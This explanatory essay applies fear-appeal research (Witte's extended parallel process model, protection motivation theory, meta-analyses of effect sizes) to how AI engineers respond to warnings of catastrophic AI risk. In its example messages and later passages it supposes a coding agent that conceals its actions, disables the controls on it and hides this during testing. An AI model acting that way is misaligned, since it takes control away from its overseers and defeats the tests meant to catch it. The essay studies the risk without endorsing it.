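# How warnings about catastrophic AI risk shape engineers' protective action versus denial

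## What the warnings say and how engineers can respond

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Since 2023, prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned of it, and the engineers who build AI systems are among the people they hope to reach. Some engineers respond with safety work. Others reject the warnings, avoid the subject, or believe the warnings but carry on as before. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the early 1950s, mainly with messages about health, and have theories about when a frightening message leads people to act and when they reject or avoid it. Engineers are a difficult test case for those theories because, unlike smokers warned about cigarettes, they help make the product they are warned about.

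Much of the worry concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is difficult because of how developers make these systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that a model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights, and that training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make good answers more probable. The resulting system works, but nobody has written down what it will aim at, and nobody can determine this from the weights. Developers can only reward behaviour they observe. A system may behave well in training for reasons that no longer apply once it has more power or runs unmonitored.

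### Three warnings

The shortest warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, date or remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he left out remedies on purpose, because a long list of them "dilutes the message" and the aim was to unite people who disagreed about what to do.

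Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed a different open letter, calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few of the signatures came from the leading laboratories. This is what one would expect if laboratory staff were willing to endorse a warning only when it came with no request for action, but the two texts also differed in wording, sponsor and timing, so the comparison can't establish that the request was the reason.

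In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their argument starts from the training process described above and adds an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced a liking for sweetness, and humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. They think training will similarly give AI systems drives that match human wishes only under training conditions. Such a system could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land. They argue that humans would lose to something much more intelligent than themselves, even though nobody can predict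 exactly how. The last part of the book is more hopeful. According to AI Frontiers, it gives the Cold War and the ozone layer as examples of dangers that governments managed together.

That remedy is for governments and whole industries, and an individual engineer may wonder what to do. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has tried to help. Its page on the book, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, ends with introductory reading, resources for building skills and help with finding a job in the field.

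Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) issued the most recent of the three warnings, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 10 November 2026. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance.

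Lifland and colleagues add that companies "are not on track to align" such a system, and urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, as "not a recommendation or exhortation", so the group's purpose has changed as well as its forecast.

### The parts of a fear appeal

Psychologists would class all three as fear appeals, or something close to it. A fear appeal presents a danger in order to change behaviour, and usually recommends an action to avert the danger. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguish four kinds of content. Severity is how grave the harm would be, and susceptibility is how likely it is to reach the audience. Response efficacy is how much the recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy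 is the audience's ability to carry it out. The two invented messages below, one for a gardener and one for an engineer, contain all four.

| Part | Message about tetanus | Message to an AI engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Tetanus can kill you. | A coding agent that conceals its actions could disable the controls on it, and people might never regain them. |
| Susceptibility | The bacteria live in garden soil, and your last booster was fifteen years ago. | The agent your team releases next month will have access to those controls. |
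| Response efficacy | The vaccine prevents almost every case. | A week of hostile testing, with colleagues trying to provoke bad behaviour, exposes many such faults before release. |
| Self-efficacy | The clinic on your street gives the injection in ten minutes. | You know how to run the tests, and your manager has set the week aside. |

The two columns differ most in the third row. Decades of medical records support the claim about the vaccine. No comparable record exists for tests meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a system that conceals its actions might also conceal them during the tests. An engineer can therefore doubt that the tests would work without wanting to escape the message's first two claims.

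Susceptibility is easy to confuse with plain statistics. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes two versions of a breast cancer message. Both state that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease, but only the high-susceptibility version adds, "You also run that risk!" The content of a message also differs from its effect, since a writer can depict a grave danger and leave the reader unmoved. Perceived threat is what the reader comes to believe about severity and susceptibility. Of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, only 71 measured the reader's fear directly.

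Real messages often lack one or more of the parts. The 2023 statement is almost entirely about severity. When Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, he wrote to the colleagues he was leaving: "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed" (Goldman, 2024). His message is strong on self-efficacy but vague about what anyone should actually do. Some messages even contain negative efficacy information. Bigsby and Albarracín describe experimental texts that told women breast self-examination was hard to carry out and poor at detecting cancer. The equivalent for an engineer would be a warning that AI will probably kill everyone and that nothing done inside a company can change it.

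These distinctions matter under Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992. In this model, perceived threat and efficacy together determine whether people try to reduce the danger (danger control) or their own fear of it (fear control).

### Acting on a warning and turning away from it

For an engineer, protective action means anything he or she does that could lower the risk:

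- doing safety research, or moving to a team that does it
- testing a system beyond what the schedule requires, and recording what turns up
- limiting what a system can reach or do without human approval
- raising a concern with a manager, the board, a regulator or the public
- delaying a release, or refusing to work on it
- organising with colleagues to press the employer for any of these, or for a pause

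Quitting is harder to classify as a protective response. In a forum post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one writer begged laboratory staff to quit at once. Another person replied that the replacement would probably be nearly as good at the work and much less worried about the risk, so humanity is better off if the worried person stays. Other replies suggested a strike or a union. The thread isn't evidence of what laboratory staff think, but it shows people who agree about the severity of a danger and disagree entirely about response efficacy. Some of them were in effect arguing for collective efficacy, the belief that a group can reduce a danger that its members cannot reduce alone.

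Health researchers often use a looser standard. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* counts seeking information and forming an intention among the danger-control responses. An engineer who reads three papers on alignment and intends to act has made a start, but has not yet made the company's system any less risky.

Engineers can also respond by not acting, through dismissal or denial. Dismissal is the rejection of a warning, whether for good reasons or defensively. Roose mentions sceptics who thought in 2023 that the technology was too immature to threaten anyone's existence, and who worried more about biased and incorrect answers. They had a reason for their dismissal, and it was open to revision as the technology improved. Denial is dismissal driven by the wish to be rid of the threat. For example, an engineer might trust the company's safety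 tests whenever the results are good but consider the same tests worthless when they would delay her release. One usually can't tell from a single remark whether a dismissal is denial. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a survey of AI researchers in which one respondent, asked what worried them most about AI, answered, "Nothing, it's just a software." That might be a considered view of what software can do, or a way of closing the subject.

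A fatalist accepts that the danger is real but thinks nothing he does will change it. He may reason that a competitor will build the system anyway, so he may as well take the salary. Avoidance means keeping away from information about the danger, or from thinking about it. An engineer might, for example, mute the company's safety channel and never open a risk report. Older research tends to group some of these responses together. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises 1953 work by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who used "defensive avoidance" for losing interest in a message, forgetting it and denying that the threat mattered. But a person can deny AI risk while regularly arguing about it, or avoid the topic while privately believing the warning.

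### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on fear appeals comes from experiments in which one group receives the message and another receives a weaker message or none. Researchers usually report the outcome as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of the warned group} - \text{average of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

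Suppose engineers rate their intention to run extra safety tests on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparison group averages 4.0, the warned group averages 4.45, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The effect size *d* is the difference of 0.45 divided by 1.5, or 0.3. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 62% of the warned engineers score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) follows the usual convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues report for fear appeals is therefore closer to small than to medium.

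Such an average comes from a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier experiments on one question. Bigsby and Albarracín searched three databases, found 821 candidate manuscripts and kept the 84 that met their conditions, which included a message intended to frighten, a comparison group and a measure of intention or behaviour. These yielded 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Where a study measured both intention and behaviour, they averaged the two. That is reasonable for comparing one kind of message with another, but readers can't learn from the pooled figure how much people did.

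That is the figure we would most like to have for engineers. An attitude is an overall evaluation ("testing before release is a good thing"), an intention is a decision to act ("I will run the tests this week"), and behaviour is running the tests. The effect tends to shrink between attitude and behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) gathered 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. McDermott (2016) notes that an average change of *d* = 0.66 in intention went with a change of 0.36 in behaviour.

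The drop from intention to action can be larger when the danger is shared. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a video about climate action raised viewers' belief in their own efficacy, but only 2% of them then took any action, and only briefly. Researchers often don't measure behaviour at all. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and includes just one study that did. That study found that adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus vaccination made no difference to how many people got the injection.

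### An unusual audience

Almost all of these experiments involve people who face an outside danger or mainly endanger themselves. AI engineers, by contrast, help create the danger they are warned about. Roose noted how odd it was for industry leaders to warn about a technology that many of them were racing to build. A warning to engineers therefore carries an accusation that a tetanus leaflet does not, and they may resist that accusation regardless of how they respond to the threat itself.

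Acting on the warning can also require a large sacrifice. An injection takes ten minutes, while someone who refuses to work on a release may lose a job, a large income, and the respect earned by doing difficult work well. Some theorists have predicted that mentioning death would weaken a message that asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this prediction and found no support for it. That is mildly reassuring, but the studies they collected were about health habits, and a career is much more to give up.

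An AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Vaccination protects a gardener from tetanus whatever the neighbours do, but an engineer who stops work on a dangerous system is still exposed to the systems other companies build, and most of the benefit of any caution goes to strangers. Fatalism is therefore more reasonable for an engineer than for a gardener. Advice aimed at individuals may also fail, however able they are, if they lack collective efficacy, the belief that they can reduce the risk by acting together.

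Engineers who train models can check a forecast against what the models have recently done, whereas patients mostly take their doctor's word. The AI Futures Project invites this kind of checking. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. An engineer who discounted the scenario in early 2026 could cite that figure in support, but it has been out of date since the November update raised it to around 75%.

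Expertise may bias judgment as well as inform it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. But ten is a very small sample, and the experts had presumably heard the arguments before. Kestin and Soares also point out that AI researchers in general may lean either way. They understand the technical obstacles better than most, which could raise their estimates, but people who expect the work to end in disaster are less likely to have chosen it as a career.

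## The theory of how threat and efficacy combine

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students illustrated lectures on dental hygiene, some much more frightening than others. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that the mildest lecture changed attitudes more than the most frightening one, and that the change lasted longer. Janis and Feshbach found that frightened listeners could respond both with the defensive avoidance described earlier and with aggression towards the speaker, for example by rejecting the arguments.

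### From fear to protection motivation

Other experimenters found that frightening messages persuaded better than mild ones, and some found no difference at all. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, review the theories that tried to make sense of this. The simplest treats fear as an unpleasant state that people want to end, and assumes that they end it by doing what the message recommends. If *x* is the frightening content of a message, *y* the fear it produces and *z* the audience's agreement, then the correlations between them should satisfy

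$$r_{xz} = r_{xy} \times r_{yz}$$

Suppose content correlates 0.5 with fear, and fear correlates 0.4 with agreement. Content should then correlate only 0.2 with agreement. According to a rival theory, frightened people stop listening. In that case, the correlation between fear and agreement ($r_{yz}$) is negative, and so is the predicted correlation between content and agreement.

Janis later suggested that both theories were right, but at different levels of fear. Slightly worried people reassure themselves and forget the matter, and terrified people are too agitated to take in advice. Moderate fear works best, so a graph of persuasion against fear looks like an upside-down U. But Janis let the peak move with the topic, the situation and the listener's personality, so whenever a very frightening message worked, one could say that it hadn't yet reached the peak. Pooled experiments have not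 supported the curve either.

Kenneth Higbee's version of the inverted U is still interesting for AI. He proposed that the more severe a depicted harm is, the less probable people consider it. An engineer might then believe a warning that a model will leak customer data but not a warning that it will cause human extinction, partly because extinction is so much worse.

In 1970 Howard Leventhal stopped treating fear as the single cause of people's responses to threats and separated danger control from fear control. In danger control people attend to the threat, while in fear control they attend to their own feelings. An engineer who learns that an agent has been concealing its actions could open the logs to investigate, which is danger control, or close the report to feel less afraid, which is fear control. Both processes can run at once, and the second can interfere with the first. Leventhal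 did not specify when each process would dominate, so Boster and Mongeau considered his theory untestable because it allowed for any experimental result.

In 1975, Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory, in which three beliefs multiply to produce the motivation to protect oneself: how bad the event would be (*N*, for noxiousness), how probable it is if one does nothing (*P*), and how well the recommended response works (*E*).

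$$M = N \times P \times E$$

Suppose an engineer rates each factor on a scale from 0 to 1. She gives catastrophe a 1 for badness and 0.5 for probability, but gives the proposed safety test a 0 because she thinks it is useless. Her motivation is 1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0. If a new forecast persuades her to raise the probability to 0.9, her motivation is still 0, so in this formula the extra worry neither helps nor does harm.

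Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added a belief about the person. They gave 153 undergraduate smokers made-up educational essays that varied the probability and seriousness of the harm from smoking, the benefit of quitting, and the reader's ability to control the habit. The theory has since grown further. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, describe two appraisals, one of the threat and one of the means of coping with it. Written as rough sums rather than exact laws, they are:

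$$\text{threat appraisal} = \text{severity} + \text{susceptibility} - \text{rewards of carrying on}$$

$$\text{coping appraisal} = \text{response efficacy} + \text{self-efficacy} - \text{response costs}$$

The pleasure of a cigarette is a reward for continuing to smoke. A response cost is something unpleasant about the recommended action. *Protection motivation theory*, a guide from Newcastle University, gives nicotine withdrawal as an example.

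### Witte's model, step by step

Kim Witte wanted to explain why fear appeals fail. According to *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012), earlier theorists had put everyone who ignored the advice into one category. Witte thought this category included both people the message had left unmoved and people who were controlling their fear. These two groups look the same from the outside because neither changes its behavior. To tell them apart, Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, combined Leventhal's two processes with the beliefs about threat and efficacy in Rogers's theory.

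People first appraise the threat. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains that people who find a danger trivial or irrelevant have no motive to think further about the message, so they don't respond to it. Her example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health authorities advised about 80 million households to test for it. Tests were cheap and simple, and no industry objected, but few people tested, because most thought the gas less dangerous than it is and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average. Those who suspected a serious problem at home were more inclined to test.

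If the threat seems serious, people then appraise efficacy. When a message leaves efficacy out, as the one-sentence statement of 2023 did, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs. Two engineers could therefore react in opposite ways to the same sentence about extinction if one has seen safety research catch a serious fault and the other has seen managers ignore it.

In Witte's account, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they respond mainly with danger control or fear control. As long as efficacy outweighs threat, danger control dominates, and people change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. Beyond it, fear control takes over, and people avoid the subject, deny or play down the danger, or conclude that the writer is manipulating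 them, which psychologists call reactance.

People who are confident in the remedy never reach the critical point, and a greater threat makes them more willing to act. People with no confidence in it reach that point immediately. People with moderate confidence cope with a growing threat for a while, then suddenly find it insurmountable, so a strong warning can fail with them when a weaker one would have worked.

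Reassurance can also fail if it addresses only the threat. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities insisted that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, in which only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. A company that answers its engineers' worries by declaring extinction unlikely may be making the same mistake, since the engineers might rather know who can stop a release and how.

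### A score for three engineers

Witte also proposed a way to estimate which process dominates in a given person. A questionnaire measures perceived threat and perceived efficacy, and the researcher standardises each, so that 0 is the group's average and +1 is one standard deviation above it. The score, which she calls the discriminating value, is the difference:

$$D = z_{\text{efficacy}} - z_{\text{threat}}$$

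A positive score predicts danger control, and a negative score predicts fear control. Here are three engineers, with invented names and numbers:

| Engineer | Threat | Efficacy | Score | Prediction from the score alone | Prediction from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 | Danger control | Danger control |
| Tom | +1.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 | Fear control | Fear control |
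| Lena | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | Danger control | No response |

Lena has the highest score, but she has no reason to act. Her score is high only because she sees so little danger, much like the householders who ignored radon. The subtraction skips the first step of Witte's own model, so it needs a minimum level of threat, *T*\*. Below that level, the model predicts no response, whatever the score. Above it, the sign of *D* determines whether the model predicts protective action or denial. Witte gives no value for *T*\*. The table assumes that Lena is below it and Priya and Tom are above it.

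It would be better to set that minimum on the original answers, for example at 4 out of 7 for both severity and susceptibility, than on the standardised scale. In a laboratory full of very worried people, an engineer at −1.5 on the standardised scale might still be fairly worried. The two answers should be checked separately because a high one can offset a very low one in a sum. An engineer who gives extinction 7 for severity and 1 for susceptibility has the same total as one who answers 4 to both, though only the second thinks extinction at all likely.

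Another problem with standardising is that it sets the average of each scale to zero, so any group's scores also average zero, however frightened or confident its members are. In Witte's first pilot study the formula put 20 people in danger control and 19 in fear control, and in the second the split was 78 to 67. Suppose a laboratory announced that its main alignment method had failed, and every engineer's sense of efficacy fell by the same amount. If a researcher standardised the new answers within the laboratory, nobody's score would change, so the scores could be used to rank colleagues but not to detect the loss of efficacy they all shared.

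The pilot results were weak. The participants were students who read a message about AIDS and condoms. In both studies, those with positive scores (the danger-control group) had better attitudes to condoms than the fear-control group, but the two groups' intentions did not differ reliably. The second study, which began with 146 students, also asked about behaviour six weeks later. Average condom use was 3.96 in the danger-control group and 3.63 in the fear-control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The danger-control group was also slightly more likely to call the message exaggerated, the reverse of what Witte had predicted. She suggested that people who were already protecting themselves might feel able to dismiss a warning. She presented all these results as preliminary.

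Giving engineers such a questionnaire would raise a problem Witte had when she asked students about AIDS. Nearly all of them rated the disease as extremely serious, which left little variation to measure, so she had them rank it against drowning, burning and other ways to die. Almost all engineers would presumably give extinction the top rating too, so differences in perceived threat would come mostly from how likely they think it is.

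### Two warnings about extinction

Suppose an engineer hears from someone she trusts that AI will probably cause human extinction and that alignment may be impossible, and she believes both claims. She rates the severity as high as it can be, and her susceptibility too, since she would die with everyone else. She may be an excellent alignment researcher, but Ferrara and colleagues stress that response efficacy and self-efficacy must both be high, and she now believes her work may be futile. Threat outweighs efficacy, so the model predicts fear control. It also predicts that a more vivid warning would only strengthen her avoidance or denial.

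Witte's example of a thought that leads to fear control, "it's too late for me", is already fatalistic, so in her model fatalism comes before denial and avoidance and helps cause them. Under this model, a fatalist who still sees a grave danger should be frightened and eventually try to stop thinking about it. Engineers who calmly state a high probability of catastrophe for years while doing nothing about it would be evidence against the model.

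The same warning could also include a task. The engineer hears that three months of work with two colleagues could produce a test that catches coding agents when they conceal their actions, and that an early version has already caught two. If she believes this, the model predicts danger control. It also predicts that she will work harder than if the same task had come with a mild warning, because the threat determines the strength of the response.

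But an engineer may be able to do a task that wouldn't prevent extinction. The test might seem effective against the risk of a bad release but hopeless against the end of humanity. This is Witte's case of moderate efficacy, in which an increase in threat pushes people past the critical point. Someone writing to engineers could explain how the task would reduce the larger danger, if it would. Otherwise, it might be wiser to warn about the part of the danger that the task addresses.

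The prediction also depends on which action the engineer has in mind. If alignment is impossible, alignment research has no response efficacy, but a halt to development looks more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this position. An engineer could share their pessimism about alignment and still believe that a halt would work, but she could not bring one about by herself.

### What acting costs, and who has to act

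Witte's model does not treat response costs as a separate factor. In an example about breast cancer screening in rural Bangladesh, Ferrara and colleagues treat "I do not have the time or money to get screened" as a sign of low self-efficacy. That fits a woman who can't afford the trip better than an engineer who could resign this afternoon and thinks resigning would help, but doesn't want to lose the salary. Protection motivation theory describes the engineer better, because it separates what people can do from what they are willing to give up. She may have decided that the salary matters more to her, without denying the risk. Balla and Hagger report that higher response costs are associated with lower motivation and less protective behaviour, though the reviews they cite found few studies that had measured these costs.

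Pay can be treated as a reward for carrying on or as a cost of leaving, but it should be counted only once. The same applies to anything else an engineer would lose by leaving. Protective actions also differ greatly in how much an engineer could lose by taking them. She may lose almost nothing by doing a week of extra testing, while a public complaint could end her employment in the industry. The same warning probably would not make both actions equally likely.

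Losing a race to a competitor is harder to classify, because it can involve both response cost and response efficacy. If a delay loses the company customers, that is a response cost, and a manager could reduce it by promising not to penalise the team. But the engineer may also think that a less careful company would release the same thing a month later. That is a doubt about response efficacy, which her manager can't resolve with a promise.

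Sometimes the recommended action is itself frightening. Ferrara and colleagues begin with a woman in Namibia who said she would rather her baby die than take a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing on HIV. She was terrified of AIDS, but she was also afraid that taking the drug and feeding her baby formula would make them both outcasts. More information about the disease would not have eased that second fear. Similarly, an engineer who fears her colleagues' contempt needs some assurance about how they will react, which a grimmer forecast about AI won't provide.

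In Namibia, Rachel Smith, Ferrara and Witte interviewed 400 people living near a mission hospital and extended the model to cover stigma and collective efficacy. They wanted to know whether people would shelter orphans or neighbours with HIV, a decision that depends heavily on what the rest of the community thinks. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* applies the model to health workers whose emergency work protects other people. These workers are more like AI engineers than most subjects of this research are, but they can usually see whom they help by turning up for a shift.

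Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and a delay by one would hardly matter while a delay by all five would matter a great deal. An engineer may then have little faith in refusing alone and much more in everyone refusing together. If doubt about the others is holding her back, news that engineers at the other four companies have promised to refuse could move her more than any new estimate of the danger. It would raise collective efficacy and remove most of the competitive disadvantage of refusing.

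### Popova's critique

In her 2012 review, *The Extended Parallel Process Model*, Lucy Popova thought Witte's model had strong theoretical foundations, but she found inconsistencies in how it defined and measured some of its concepts. Researchers had never explicitly tested many of its propositions, and the results for the others were mixed, so none had clear support.

The theory is vague about the critical point, for example. Witte wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet explored it, and that its position probably depended on the topic, the population and the individual. Much like the movable peak of Janis's curve, it can be placed to fit either result, because a frightening message's success can be explained by saying the audience had not reached the critical point, and its failure by saying they had.

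The limited role of fear is another weakness of the theory. Witte had promised to restore fear as a central variable, but *Building an Integrative Fear Appeal Theory through System Dynamics* points out how little it does in her propositions. Fear leads directly only to fear control. It affects danger control indirectly, through perceived threat, and only when efficacy is high. Most researchers do not measure fear and, as Tannenbaum and colleagues note, citing Popova, assume that it explains a message's effect.

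Some results contradict the model more directly. It predicts that efficacy makes no difference to people who see little threat. Yet a meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen, summarised by Ferrara and colleagues, found more support for a simpler rule, in which threat and efficacy each add a separate effect. If this carries over to engineers, teaching Lena to run safety tests might be worthwhile even before she is worried, because she might run them out of professional pride. Ferrara and colleagues also describe a study from Malawi in which efficacy altered the link between perceived risk and the intention to stay monogamous, but not the link between perceived risk and the intention to use condoms.

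Defenders of the model have answered mostly with further research. Maloney, Lapinski and Witte reviewed how well the data matched the model's predictions in *Fear appeals and persuasion*, but their review appeared a year before Popova's and so could not respond to her. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 college students twice during the COVID-19 pandemic about social distancing. Their results supported every hypothesis about danger control, the part of the model that predicts action. But a student can practice social distancing alone and immediately, whereas most of what would make AI safer takes time and requires other people.

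For engineers, the theory's vagueness may matter more than the missing tests, because it can explain either response to a warning after the fact. If a laboratory's staff stay silent, one can suppose that they saw no threat, or that they saw a terrible one and no remedy. If they start a safety project, one can suppose that they saw both a threat and a remedy. Witte and Allen acknowledged that in experiments it is hard to know which process dominates unless someone has measured or manipulated efficacy. A fair test would measure what engineers believe about the danger and the available remedies before the warning arrives, and then record what they do.

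## What the meta-analyses of fear appeals found

Pooled experiments support part of Witte's model. Frightening messages usually have a small effect in the intended direction, and a larger one when they describe a remedy that works. The evidence that warnings without a remedy do harm is much weaker, and researchers still dispute it.

### Six syntheses and their averages

The oldest of the six main syntheses, Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), compared strong frightening messages with weak ones. *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk* (de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, 2007) looked separately at messages about how grave a danger is and messages about how likely it is to reach the reader. Two others used stricter inclusion criteria. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy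 and measured behavior. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) included only experiments that made people feel more at risk. The syntheses by Tannenbaum and colleagues and by Bigsby and Albarracín included a much wider range of experiments.

| Synthesis | Which experiments counted | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Strong against weak fear appeals | 8 to 24 studies for each estimate about efficacy | Strong messages persuade more, and change behaviour most when efficacy is high |
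| De Hoog and colleagues | Messages about severity or susceptibility | 12 studies of intention and 6 of behaviour for response efficacy | Severity improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour; susceptibility improved only intentions and behaviour |
| Peters and colleagues | Threat and efficacy both varied, behaviour recorded | 6 studies | Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31) |
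| Sheeran and colleagues | Only experiments that significantly raised people's sense of risk | 7 or 8 comparisons for each estimate about efficacy | *d* = 0.31 for intention, 0.23 for behaviour |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | A frightening message against a milder one or none; attitudes, intentions or behaviour | 248 samples, 27,372 people | *d* = 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The same comparison, but only intentions or behaviour, and only if the efficacy content was known | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | *d* = 0.31 |

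The averages of 0.29 and 0.31 agree partly because they come from many of the same experiments. Bigsby and Albarracín began with the list that Tannenbaum and colleagues had compiled, kept 54% of it, and added only 15 comparisons from their own search. Sheeran and colleagues left out all warnings that failed because nobody believed them, and behaviour still changed by only 0.23. Convincing engineers that they are in danger may be hard, and doing so would probably not be enough to make them take protective action.

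To see how small these effects are, suppose we pick one warned person and one unwarned person at random. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the warned person scores higher is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With no effect at all, the chance is 50%. An effect of 0.21 raises it to 56%, 0.29 to 58% and 0.43 to 62%. So if a warning had the average effect on a laboratory's engineers, an unwarned engineer would still be more willing to act than a warned one in about 42 of every 100 such pairs.

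Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both of the largest syntheses, described the 2015 result more generously. In PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*, she says that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", though she adds that the effect is small and no panacea. An effect of 0.29 can double the rate of only very rare responses. It would raise a rate of 1% to about 2%, but a rate of 10% to only 16%. Engineers rarely resign in protest or complain to a regulator, so a warning might double the number who do without changing what nearly all the others do.

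Individual results in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection range from −1.57, for 52 smokers in a 1966 experiment, to 3.01, for 72 women in a 2010 one. They estimate that about 85% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. (Bigsby and Albarracín give 23%, but they seem to have calculated it from a model that already accounted for some of those differences.) The average of 0.29 is therefore a poor guide to how a particular message will affect a particular audience, and it helps to know what the more successful messages had in common.

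### What the stronger messages had in common

Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted their samples by message content and recommended behavior. The 95% intervals below give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Message or advice | *d* | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
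| One-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Severity alone | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Mentions death, and the advice threatens self-esteem | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.18 | 18 |
| Does not mention death, and the advice threatens self-esteem | 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.96 | 6 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

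Messages with an efficacy statement had twice the effect of messages without one. Messages that asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, also had twice the effect of messages that asked for a habit, such as exercising. But these features were not randomly assigned across the 248 samples. Vaccination is a one-time action that most people already trust as a remedy, so part of the apparent advantage of one-time actions may come from that trust.

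Most work that would make AI safer has to be repeated, like exercise, rather than done once, like vaccination. Engineers can sign a statement once, but they have to test every new model for concealed behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that researchers look for ways to present a recurring behaviour as a single one. Engineers can sometimes turn it into one by writing an automated test that blocks a release until the model passes. Asking engineers to write such a test might make a warning more effective than asking them to stay constantly vigilant, but no one has compared the two.

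Messages about severity alone did worse than messages that also told people they were personally at risk, but the gap of 0.16 could be chance. Tannenbaum and colleagues count two groups as different only when their intervals do not overlap, and these overlap slightly. The results for behaviour are more suggestive, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.42 for severity alone, which includes zero, and 0.24 to 0.63 for severity with susceptibility. On this evidence, the 2023 statement on extinction, which emphasises severity, would be better at changing engineers' views than their behaviour.

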